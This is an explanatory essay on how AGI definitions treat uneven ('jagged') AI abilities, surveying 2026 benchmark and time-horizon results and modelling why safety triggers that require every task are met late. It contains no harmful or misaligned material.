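# Uneven AI abilities and the use of all-tasks AGI definitions as triggers for action

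## Background: AGI definitions, uneven ability and action triggers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are about as broad as a person's, rather than a system for one job such as playing chess. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces the phrase to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. The researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized it among computer scientists in the 2000s. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explained in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024) that the term appealed to some researchers who felt, after the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, that their field was pursuing single games and neglecting broadly capable machines.

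People agree on roughly that much, but not on when a system qualifies as AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) reviews the best-known definitions and finds no consensus in industry or academia. The disagreement has practical consequences because forecasters have posed questions about the arrival of AGI, and companies have put the term into contracts and pledges.

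### Four choices in a definition

Anyone who defines AGI has to decide which tasks count. In 2007 Legg and Marcus Hutter included every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, and Goldfeder and colleagues object that no system with finite resources could do well across all of them. Most later definitions are limited to what humans do. Some cover the intellectual tasks that people do, others only the tasks that people can do at a computer, and others only paid work. OpenAI's charter takes the last approach, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

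The word "most" in that sentence is a separate choice about how many of the tasks a system has to manage, and it lets a system fail a good number and still qualify. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) reserves the top of its generality scale for an agent that can do "the entire suite of human cognitive tasks across all domains". An all-tasks definition is one like this, which a system satisfies only if it matches humans on every item in some range. A commenter on the LessWrong post *agi is here* spelled out the implication that an AI is narrow and not general if anyone can name one computer task that a typical person can do and the AI cannot.

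Comparing AI with "a typical person" also requires choosing which people to compare it with. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that "human-level" has no agreed set of tasks behind it and no agreed way of adding abilities together. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind use percentiles of skilled adults. For each task they count only the adults who have the skill, so an AI's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate people. Their "Competent AGI" reaches the median of that group on most cognitive tasks, and their "Expert AGI" reaches the 90th percentile. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the bar at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", meaning one such adult and not the pooled knowledge of all of them. The strictest standard is probably one of the sample definitions in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star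 goal of AI research* (2025), under which AI must perform "all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans".

Early ideas of AGI included physical work. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected machines that could read Shakespeare and grease a car, and people often credit Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak with a test in which a machine enters a stranger's home and makes a pot of coffee. Robots stayed clumsy, and according to Mitchell, the common definitions then lost their connection with the physical world. Helen Toner describes the same change in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025) and doubts that cognitive and physical work can be cleanly separated. An event planner can do most of the job online, but will probably do it worse without visiting the venue. A senior chemist who advises a younger one by video call is doing "cognitive" work, but the advice draws on decades of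 handling equipment.

| Definition | Tasks that count | How many | Which humans | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, charter | Economically valuable work | Most | Not specified | Not specified |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | Cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | Most | Median adult who has the skill | Not required |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten broad cognitive abilities | All ten | Well-educated adult | Excluded |
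| LessWrong commenter | Anything a person can do at a computer | All | Typical person | Excluded |

A system might outdo most professionals at programming, mathematics, translation and legal drafting but retain nothing from one week to the next. If those strengths extend to most cognitive tasks, it is a Competent AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues would not call it AGI, because long-term memory is one of their ten abilities. The LessWrong commenter would need only one counterexample, such as a correspondence that an office worker can pick up after a month and the system cannot. Whether it satisfies OpenAI's wording depends on how much paid work a person could do without remembering last week, which is hard to judge without going through the jobs one by one.

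### Where "jagged" comes from

Researchers call a profile like this jagged, meaning that it is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. The term comes from a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, in which 758 management consultants worked with or without OpenAI's GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the work and were 25.1% faster than those without it. On a problem beyond the model's abilities, only 60 to 71% of consultants with GPT-4 found the right answer, compared with 84% of those without it.

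In *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier* (2023), published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick compares AI's ability to a fortress wall, with some towers jutting out into the countryside and other stretches folding back toward the castle. AI can do the tasks inside the wall, but nobody can see the wall, so two tasks that seem equally hard to a person may fall on opposite sides of it. For example, GPT-4 could write a sonnet but could not reliably write a poem of exactly 50 words.

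In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, posted about "jagged intelligence", a term he said he had come up with. Mollick replied by pointing to the consulting paper, and a post on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, concludes that the paper probably inspired Karpathy. By April 2026 the term had reached the general press, where Metz (2026) credited it to Karpathy in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*.

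Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a way to put a number on it. For each task they take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ*, and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*, a measure of how widely people's own scores spread:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

They cap *z* (at 3 in either direction, for example) so that one extreme result cannot outweigh the others. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the capped values across the tasks. Their worked example has only two tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had *z* values of 1.99 on competition mathematics and −1.02 on visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had values of 2.29 and 0.47, for an index of 0.91, so it was better at both tasks and more even across them.

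Results on two tasks are very weak evidence about either model, and the paper uses them only as an illustration. The formula is useful mainly because it defines jaggedness precisely, as unevenness relative to people. Individual humans are uneven too, and a model with the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as its human comparison group would count as smooth. So would a model that was better than people, or worse, by the same margin at everything.

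### Whether to call present systems AGI

In spring 2026 a growing number of people on the social network X said that AGI had arrived, citing Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5.3. In *Do we already have AGI?* (April 2026), Benjamin Todd answered that it had not. He accepts that any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, because breadth and skill both come in degrees, but thinks that human level is the natural cutoff and the one most definitions use. The models of that April could read and recall text better than any person, and they handled coding tasks of several hours at an expert's level. But they were worse than almost everyone at running anything that took more than a couple of days, at visual navigation, at dealing with someone trying to scam them, and at learning from more than about a week of experience. Todd concludes that they fell short of all the prominent definitions,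 including that of the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, which requires AI to be at least as good as humans at "nearly all" cognitive things.

That verdict is firmer for some definitions than for others. A system with a few glaring weaknesses fails a definition that requires "all" cognitive tasks, and probably one that requires "nearly all". Competent AGI requires only *most* cognitive tasks, and a few weaknesses do not show that a system falls short of that. Whether it does depends on how one divides up and counts the tasks.

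To Todd, some of the gaps look like gaps in raw skill, contrary to the common reply that the raw intelligence is already there and only needs the right scaffolding (the software that turns a model into an agent). Todd adds that even if only scaffolding is missing, nobody has built it yet, so AGI still isn't here.

The rest of Todd's argument concerns how the label affects an audience. Todd argues that an AI with narrower abilities than a person's remains a tool, whereas one that can do almost everything a person can do would be more like an addition to the labor force, or even a new species, and could take over AI research. Todd therefore considers it "rhetorically deflationary" to call today's systems AGI, because people see that life has changed little and decide that AGI was never a big deal. This is a plausible guess, but Todd offers no evidence for it, and saying "AGI is not here yet"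 can make people complacent just as easily. Todd partly avoids this problem by advising everyone to drop the word where they can and talk about particular milestones, such as the automation of AI research, which Todd gives about a 25% chance of happening before 2029.

Two months earlier, four scholars at the University of California San Diego had argued the opposite in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They hold that current language models already are AGI. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they sort the evidence into three tiers, from lowest to highest: competent conversation; olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery. They find that the leading models have reached the first two, and few humans ever reach the third.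 In their view, no individual can do every cognitive task, so it makes no sense to demand that of a machine. They add that a machine doesn't need a body either, citing Stephen Hawking, who worked almost entirely through text and synthesized speech.

Todd and the San Diego group disagree more about the standard than about what the models can do. The San Diego answer is reasonable if the question is whether a system has the flexible competence that makes us call a single person intelligent. Todd's is better for judging whether it could stand in for people across the board, because most of the listed weaknesses involve things nearly everyone can do, and the Hawking example is a better defense of lacking a body than of being unable to learn from last month's work. Goldfeder and colleagues would reject both standards because they think humans are not general either. They write that Magnus Carlsen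 is good at chess only in comparison with other humans.

### Triggers and partial crossings

The choice of AGI standard matters in practice once someone makes an action wait for AGI. A trigger is a stated condition that is supposed to set off a stated action once it holds. Besides the condition and the action, it needs a measurer, who decides whether the condition holds, and an actor, who must respond. For example, under a town's flood plan, the council closes the road if the water authority finds the river at four meters by the old bridge.

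Replacing "four meters" with "AGI" weakens two parts of the trigger. The condition now depends on all four choices from the table, and unless the text settles them, people can disagree in good faith about whether it holds. Scientific American quotes Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, as saying that nobody could write a regulation to fit all the definitions. The measurer's job also gets harder. Goldfeder and colleagues complain that OpenAI's wording commits an evaluator to an ever-growing set of tasks. If the measurer is also the actor, as when a company judges its own systems, the company can resolve every ambiguity in its own favor.

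Suppose a company promises to bring in outside inspectors once its AI matches a typical professional in writing software, finding security holes, drafting contracts, running a month-long project and reading architectural plans. The AI reaches that level in software and security holes in year one, contracts in year two, projects in year three and architectural plans in year seven. Between year one and year seven, the AI meets only part of the condition, which is a partial crossing, and the company doesn't have to bring in inspectors. The inspectors would have come in year two if the promise had required most of the five abilities instead of all of them, or in year one if it had included a separate trigger for finding security holes.

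Whether the six-year wait is a defect depends on what the inspectors are for. Finding security holes is a risk-relevant ability, meaning that it could by itself contribute to severe harm, and it is no safer because the same system cannot read a floor plan. If the inspectors' job is to stop people from using the AI to break into hospitals, they arrive six years late. If the company had instead promised to pension off its staff once the AI could do everything in the office, it would be right to wait until the AI could do the last task.

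Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, generalizes the first half of that. If an AI's profile is very jagged, then by the time its worst performance matches a human's, its average and best will be far beyond it, so judging the AI by its worst performance is less cautious than it looks. Coey therefore calls worst-case performance a "lagging indicator". Morris and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on jaggedness, partly agree. They think that systems with high enough peaks could transform society long before they match people across all skills, but that a system probably needs some minimum of memory or planning before a peak in mathematics, say, has much effect on the world. If they are right, a weakness can sometimes be a real reason to wait, and an all-tasks condition is not foolish merely because it is met late.

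For each forecasting question, contract, pledge and safety policy, we therefore need to ask whether its condition is met only once AI can do every task, and whether any action needed sooner has no other trigger.

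## What AI could and could not do in late 2026

An all-tasks condition stays unmet until AI's weakest abilities are good enough, and in late 2026 they were far behind its strongest. A leading system could answer almost every question on a very hard mathematics test, but the best agents still fell short of ordinary professional standards on much paid work.

A test score alone does not show how a system compares with people. The score is the share of tasks the system completed, which depends on how hard the tasks are, so 41% on a hard test can be better than most people would manage and 90% on an easy one can be worse. Only some of the tests below include a human comparison, and those are the most useful here.

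### Mathematics and programming

AI was strongest in mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which assesses the model against proposed tests of general intelligence. Tier 4 is the hardest level of a set of problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. With a score that high, the test can measure very little further improvement.

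In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open problem that asks whether the equations for flowing fluids always have smooth solutions. Unlike test problems, it did not come with an answer that somebody already knew. According to the company, an internal model stronger than Astra generated the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the AGI Society wrote about it that month.

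One OpenAI model generated the proposed proof and another checked it, so the AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with everything that OpenAI's systems can do together. The same caution applies to combining the abilities of different companies' systems. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index, but its 164 on the software engineering index was below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. AI systems taken together can therefore have fewer weak spots than any single system, but a definition of AGI has to be applied to single systems.

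The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test in which an agent works through a computer's command line. A single score like that can hide unevenness within one line of work, such as coding. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures how well coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs on their own) do the company's research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents in that study completed 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a model after its training).

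### Computer and office work

Astra could also operate a computer fairly well. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task in simulated timings. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra scored lower on AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam, which cover office and professional work.

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to real employment. It consists of 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and a project counts as automated only if the AI's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase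 in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later automated 15.8%. The Decoder gives the later figure as 16.1% and puts it eight months after the first. An agent can do most of a project well and still fail it, so the share of the work that AI can do may be higher than 15.8%.

| Test | Kind of work | System | Score |
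|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematics | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work | GPT-6 Astra | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Office work | GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Epoch AI gave six models work that its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI ability. Epoch is one small employer with unusual work, so this is weak evidence about offices in general, but it shows that a model can have the top benchmark scores and still do work below an employer's standard.

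### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to do it, which is usually quite different from the time the AI takes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to task length. One way to write the curve is

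*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *P* is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The remaining quantity, *h*, is the 50% time horizon: when *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter. If *b* were 1, for example, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of 10 hours.

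In February 2026 METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. By May its older tasks were too easy to give reliable measurements above 16 hours, so in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading models, including Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

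METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tests included few very long tasks and METR had often guessed how long people would need for those. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong author, redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* under several assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case, but a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 hours or 92 hours.

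Equal multiples of task length do not represent equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Extending AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

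A one-week horizon also does not mean AI can do a week of work in any job. Most of METR's tasks are self-contained software work that a computer can grade, and METR expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

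The November update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives these results. It adds that newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". That is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless METR's bar is lower than usefulness. The improvement over the year is probably the more reliable finding.

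Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmark tasks and real ones is enormous. Naam compares the time horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work with estimates for the same models based on benchmark scores. At the 80% success level, the benchmark estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on September 1, Naam puts the benchmark estimate at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would make the internal figure about 12 minutes.

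These ratios probably overstate the gap. The benchmark figures are extrapolated from Epoch's general index, and some of the jobs that employees give to an agent may be impossible as stated. If more than a fifth of them were, no agent could reach 80% success at any job length. But OpenAI finds that its models do worse on jobs from its employees than on METR's original tasks, so Naam is right about the direction of the gap, even if its size is doubtful.

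### Physical skill

None of these tests requires an AI to handle physical objects. The AGI Society's benchmarks for physical ability cover specialized machines rather than Astra. One example is Waymo's self-driving cars, whose crash rates researchers have compared with those of human drivers. The cars' driving ability does not help a system that has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Physical skill is also uneven. Toner observes that automated laboratories can already do some kinds of materials research, in which a machine mixes powders or liquids and measures the properties of the result. Existing robots are poorly suited to laboratory work that involves building a part, finding that it doesn't quite work, and going back to the machine shop to make a different one.

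One explanation for AI's weakness at physical tasks is a shortage of data. People have written down much of what they know about mathematics and programming, but there is no comparable record of how hard to grip a wet glass, and robots have to collect such data by acting in the physical world in real time. An older explanation is Moravec's paradox, which Morris and colleagues trace to 1988. It holds that perception, which people find effortless, takes far more computation than abstract reasoning. Under either explanation, an all-tasks definition that includes physical work will probably take longer to meet than one that excludes it.

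### Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2

Benchmarks break work into gradable pieces. Ethan Mollick, who drew the fortress wall described earlier, instead gave Claude Fable 5.2 whole assignments before its release in November. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) reports on these trials.

Mollick first asked Fable for the most impressive thing he could share with readers on launch day. From that one prompt, with no feedback, Fable used only code to make a video with a twist ending. Mollick thought it was as good as what a human expert could make the same way. He then asked Fable to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick into a game console. There were apparently no public instructions for this. Fable studied the keyboard's two companion apps to learn how to change the lights and detect the player's input, then wrote six games that worked the first time.

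The third assignment was to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take up no more than 20 minutes of Mollick's time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell people who sell equipment to local governments about planned park and water projects before they went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues, wrote a marketing plan, proposed prices, and estimated a 20 to 40% chance of success. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get such a plan from a team of MBA students. But he stopped at a demonstration, partly because he worried that customers would pay for a poor product. The trial is therefore good evidence that Fable can plan a business, but it did not test whether Fable can run one.

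Fable showed poor taste and judgment in the fourth project. In 1941 the poet W. H. Auden taught a literature course at the University of Michigan with 6,000 pages of reading, and Mollick asked for a fun version that would teach people about poetry without punishing them. Fable built a website with a section on each of the 35 major works, annotated poems with remarks from Auden's published criticism, and had other agents check the facts. Mollick found no major errors and thinks the project would have taken people months. But Fable's first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests. When told to make something beautiful, it produced a children's game that involved ringing bells. It also wrote confident explanations of why a poem's rhythm or wording mattered without considering what Auden had said about the poem. Fable flagged none of these faults itself, though it fixed each one within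 minutes of a complaint.

Mollick is unsure whether to blame the model's taste or an unclear request, but the request did ask for something fun, so a course full of tests looks like the model's failure. One person ran these trials, apparently once each, so they show more about what Fable can do than about how often it does it. Still, the pattern matches METR's. The model did best on tasks where the result clearly worked or didn't, and worst where someone had to judge how good it was. Mollick concludes that Fable is "almost" AGI, taking AGI to mean an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He finds that its weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up).

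### When the test setup causes the weakness

Some weaknesses disappear when the tester connects the model to the test differently. In ARC Prize's benchmark ARC-AGI-3, an agent explores unfamiliar environments without instructions and must work out the goal, the rules and a plan. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that links a model to the test. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, as the AGI Society reports.

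The standard harness works the same way for every company's models, so comparisons between them are fair. But a model that loses its reasoning between requests can't use what it worked out on earlier moves, and this caused most of what looked like poor exploration.

If a definition of AGI required 90% on this test, whether Astra met it would depend entirely on the choice of harness, which few definitions mention. Setup affects other results too. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety paired newer models with stronger scaffolding (the software around the models), which may explain part of the rise in scores.

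A test's setup can also make an AI look more capable than it is. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and should borrow from psychologists who study babies and animals. She cites a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was reading unintended cues from its questioners. ARC Prize itself warns that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is not proof of AGI.

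### Why the abilities are so uneven

The best-supported explanation for this unevenness is that models get more practice at tasks whose answers a computer can check. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the approaches that scored well more likely. A computer can grade proofs and programs, so models get a lot of practice at both. Choosing a new research direction is harder to grade because success is hard to define and slow to appear. Toner gives the example of planning a child's summer around overlapping camps, reviews and friends' plans, which takes no great intellect but would be hard to write a grader for. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on checkable answers may make models' abilities more uneven, since it improves them only at what the grader rewards.

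Training data can have the same effect. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The model was trained on a million solutions to randomly scrambled puzzles, and it solved 99.9% of new random puzzles. But it failed on a puzzle one move from the solution. It even failed on a puzzle that was already solved, making a few moves and then trying to slide a tile that could not move. It had given its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

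The model failed on easy puzzles because random scrambling almost never produces them. Only about one arrangement in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the model had hardly seen any. A person who can solve the hard puzzles can solve the easy ones, but the model had learned to imitate the kind of solution in its training data. Large commercial models train on far more varied data, and the experiment cannot show how many of their failures have this cause. It does show that a model can be expert at one task and fail at a closely related one, and that a tester who samples at random may never find the failure.

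The lack of long-term memory is another likely cause. A colleague of Toner's manages a research center's finances at Georgetown University, using several awkward web portals and guidance documents that are partly out of date. The colleague also has to know whom to ask for exceptions and stay on good terms with them. A programmer can give a model a whole code base as text, but nobody can give it everything this finance job requires in the same way. A person builds up such knowledge over months, whereas a model without lasting memory has only what somebody supplies at the start of each job. METR's time horizons largely do not capture this weakness, because METR's human testers also start each task without background knowledge.

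Toner adds that AI's reliability also depends on the setting, because in some settings people try to make it fail. A scientist using AI in the laboratory has no opponent. But when a company puts an AI agent on the open web, strangers can try to trick it with hidden instructions, and an army's enemy has every reason to try to mislead the army's AI. The same model can therefore be dependable in one industry and unusable in another.

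### Whether the unevenness will last

Toner argued in October 2025 that AI may keep improving while remaining bad at important things. Most of the causes above lie in the tasks and their settings, so new models do not automatically remove them. Toner does not deny that AI could eventually outdo people at everything, or that it could be very disruptive soon, but argues that the order in which abilities arrive, and the time between them, matter more than most forecasters assume. Toner compares the process to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box. The temperature eventually evens out, but anyone inside the box would spend a long time among intense hot and cold patches.

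One argument that the gaps will close is that once AI can automate AI research, it can use that research to improve whatever it is bad at. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to endure, but they acknowledge a version of this view, in which a sufficiently advanced system directs its own learning until it has no relative weaknesses left. People who expect the gaps to close often appeal instead to a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can do everything a human remote employee does, so that companies would not have to reorganize around its weaknesses. This is a weaker argument because it assumes that the gaps have closed without explaining how.

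The research argument depends on whether AI research needs the abilities that are lagging. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Weaknesses in judgment are particularly difficult to fix. To train one out of a model, researchers need a good way to measure it, and METR found that models did poorly at designing evaluations. Humans can keep supplying the evaluations, so progress need not stop, but AI is less likely to fix all its weaknesses quickly and without human help.

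The evidence since Toner's talk supports part of each view. Individual weaknesses have shrunk quickly, as the jump from 2.5% to about 16% on the Remote Labor Index shows, and none looks permanent. But strengths have grown too. According to Naam, OpenAI's horizon on internal work grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied, so the gap between tidy and messy tasks was widening. A firmer answer would require testing successive models on the same broad set of tasks, with human scores for each, and using the jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues to measure whether profiles are getting smoother.

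## Why a test that covers every task is passed last

Even if the gaps between AI's abilities eventually close, the abilities will not all reach human level at the same time, and a rule that requires all of them will not be triggered until the slowest one does. A simple probability model helps show how long the delay could be and what lengthens or shortens it.

### The first crossing and the last

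For a list of *n* tasks, let *T*ᵢ be the time at which AI masters task *i*, meaning that it reaches the level required. An "any" rule takes effect when AI masters one task, so its date is the earliest *T*ᵢ. An "all" rule takes effect when AI has mastered every task, so its date is the latest *T*ᵢ. In the earlier example of the company that promised outside inspectors, an "any" rule would have brought them in year one, and the "all" rule brought them in year seven.

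Estimating the average gap between the two dates requires an assumption about how the *T*ᵢ vary. A simple one is that the tasks are independent and that AI has the same constant chance of mastering each remaining task in any given month, however long that task has gone unmastered. The wait for each task then follows an exponential distribution. If the average wait is *m* years, the chance that AI still has not mastered a given task after *t* years is e^(−*t*/*m*). AI progress does not really work like this, so the dates below only illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

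The same mathematics describes radioactive decay. *Exponential random variables*, a lecture by Sheffield for a probability course at MIT, uses it to find how long *n* particles take to decay. Because the tasks are independent, the chance that AI has mastered none of them by time *t* is the product of each task's chance of remaining unmastered, which is e^(−*nt*/*m*). The time until AI masters its first task therefore also has an exponential distribution, with an average of *m*/*n*. If *m* is 3 years and there are 10 tasks, that average is 0.3 years.

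Nine tasks then remain. Under the exponential assumption, a task that has held out for a year has the same expected wait ahead of it as it had at the start, so the nine tasks in effect start again. The next one falls after a further *m*/9 years on average, the one after that takes *m*/8, and so on until a single task remains, which takes *m*. Adding up the stages gives

expected last crossing = *m* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)

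For 10 tasks and *m* = 3, this is about 8.8 years. The last two tasks account for 4.5 of those years, more than the first eight combined. The date is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 3.7 years.

For 100 tasks, the first crossing comes after about 11 days and the last after about 15.6 years, which is less than double the wait for the last of 10 tasks. USC's *About Harmonic Numbers* (2023) explains that the sum in brackets is close to the natural logarithm of *n* plus 0.577. With *m* = 3, making a list ten times longer therefore adds only about 7 years to the last wait.

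One hard task can delay the last crossing more than 90 ordinary ones. If nine of the ten tasks still take 3 years on average but the tenth takes 15, the expected last crossing moves from 8.8 years to 17.2, while the first hardly moves. Skilled physical work could easily be such a task.

The same arithmetic applies to a short list of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, helping to make a biological weapon and automating AI research. If each takes 3 years on average, AI will have the first after an average of 1 year and all three after 5.5. A safeguard that starts only when AI has all three would start, on average, 4.5 years after the first dangerous ability appears.

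### "k of n" rules

A "k of n" rule is a middle course that takes effect when AI has mastered some stated number *k* of the *n* tasks. The tasks that the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose for a bet are an example. To find the expected date, one adds up the same stages as before but stops after *k* of them:

expected *k*-th crossing = *m* × (1/*n* + 1/(*n*−1) + … + 1/(*n*−*k*+1))

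The table gives the results in years for *m* = 3.

| Tasks AI must master | List of 10 | List of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Half | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| All | 8.8 | 15.6 |

The dates for half, 80% and 90% of tasks are similar for both lists, but the date for all tasks is nearly twice as late for the longer list. A definition that requires most tasks is therefore much less sensitive to how finely the tasks are divided than one that requires all of them. It is also less sensitive to a single hard task, because a "k of n" rule can be met without that task.

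But a "k of n" rule treats the tasks as interchangeable, which is a problem if some of them are dangerous. Suppose that three of the ten tasks are the dangerous abilities above and that a safeguard takes effect when AI has mastered eight. At most two tasks then remain, so AI must already have at least one dangerous ability. The safeguard therefore never takes effect before the first dangerous ability appears, and on average it takes effect more than three years afterward. An "any" rule covering only the three dangerous abilities would do better.

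"Any" rules have the opposite weakness, because they take effect almost at once if the list is long or careless. Computers have been better than people at arithmetic for decades, so a rule that counted arithmetic would already have been met when it was written. Each item on the list therefore has to be important enough to justify the action by itself.

According to Coey, best-case measures matter more when a single success is enough, as when one correct proof settles a research problem. Worst-case measures matter more when AI works across a wide domain and one mistake could do irreversible harm. By that reasoning, an "any" rule suits a safeguard against the misuse of a single ability, while an "all" rule suits a decision to let AI work unsupervised across a whole hospital.

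### Shared breakthroughs and linked tasks

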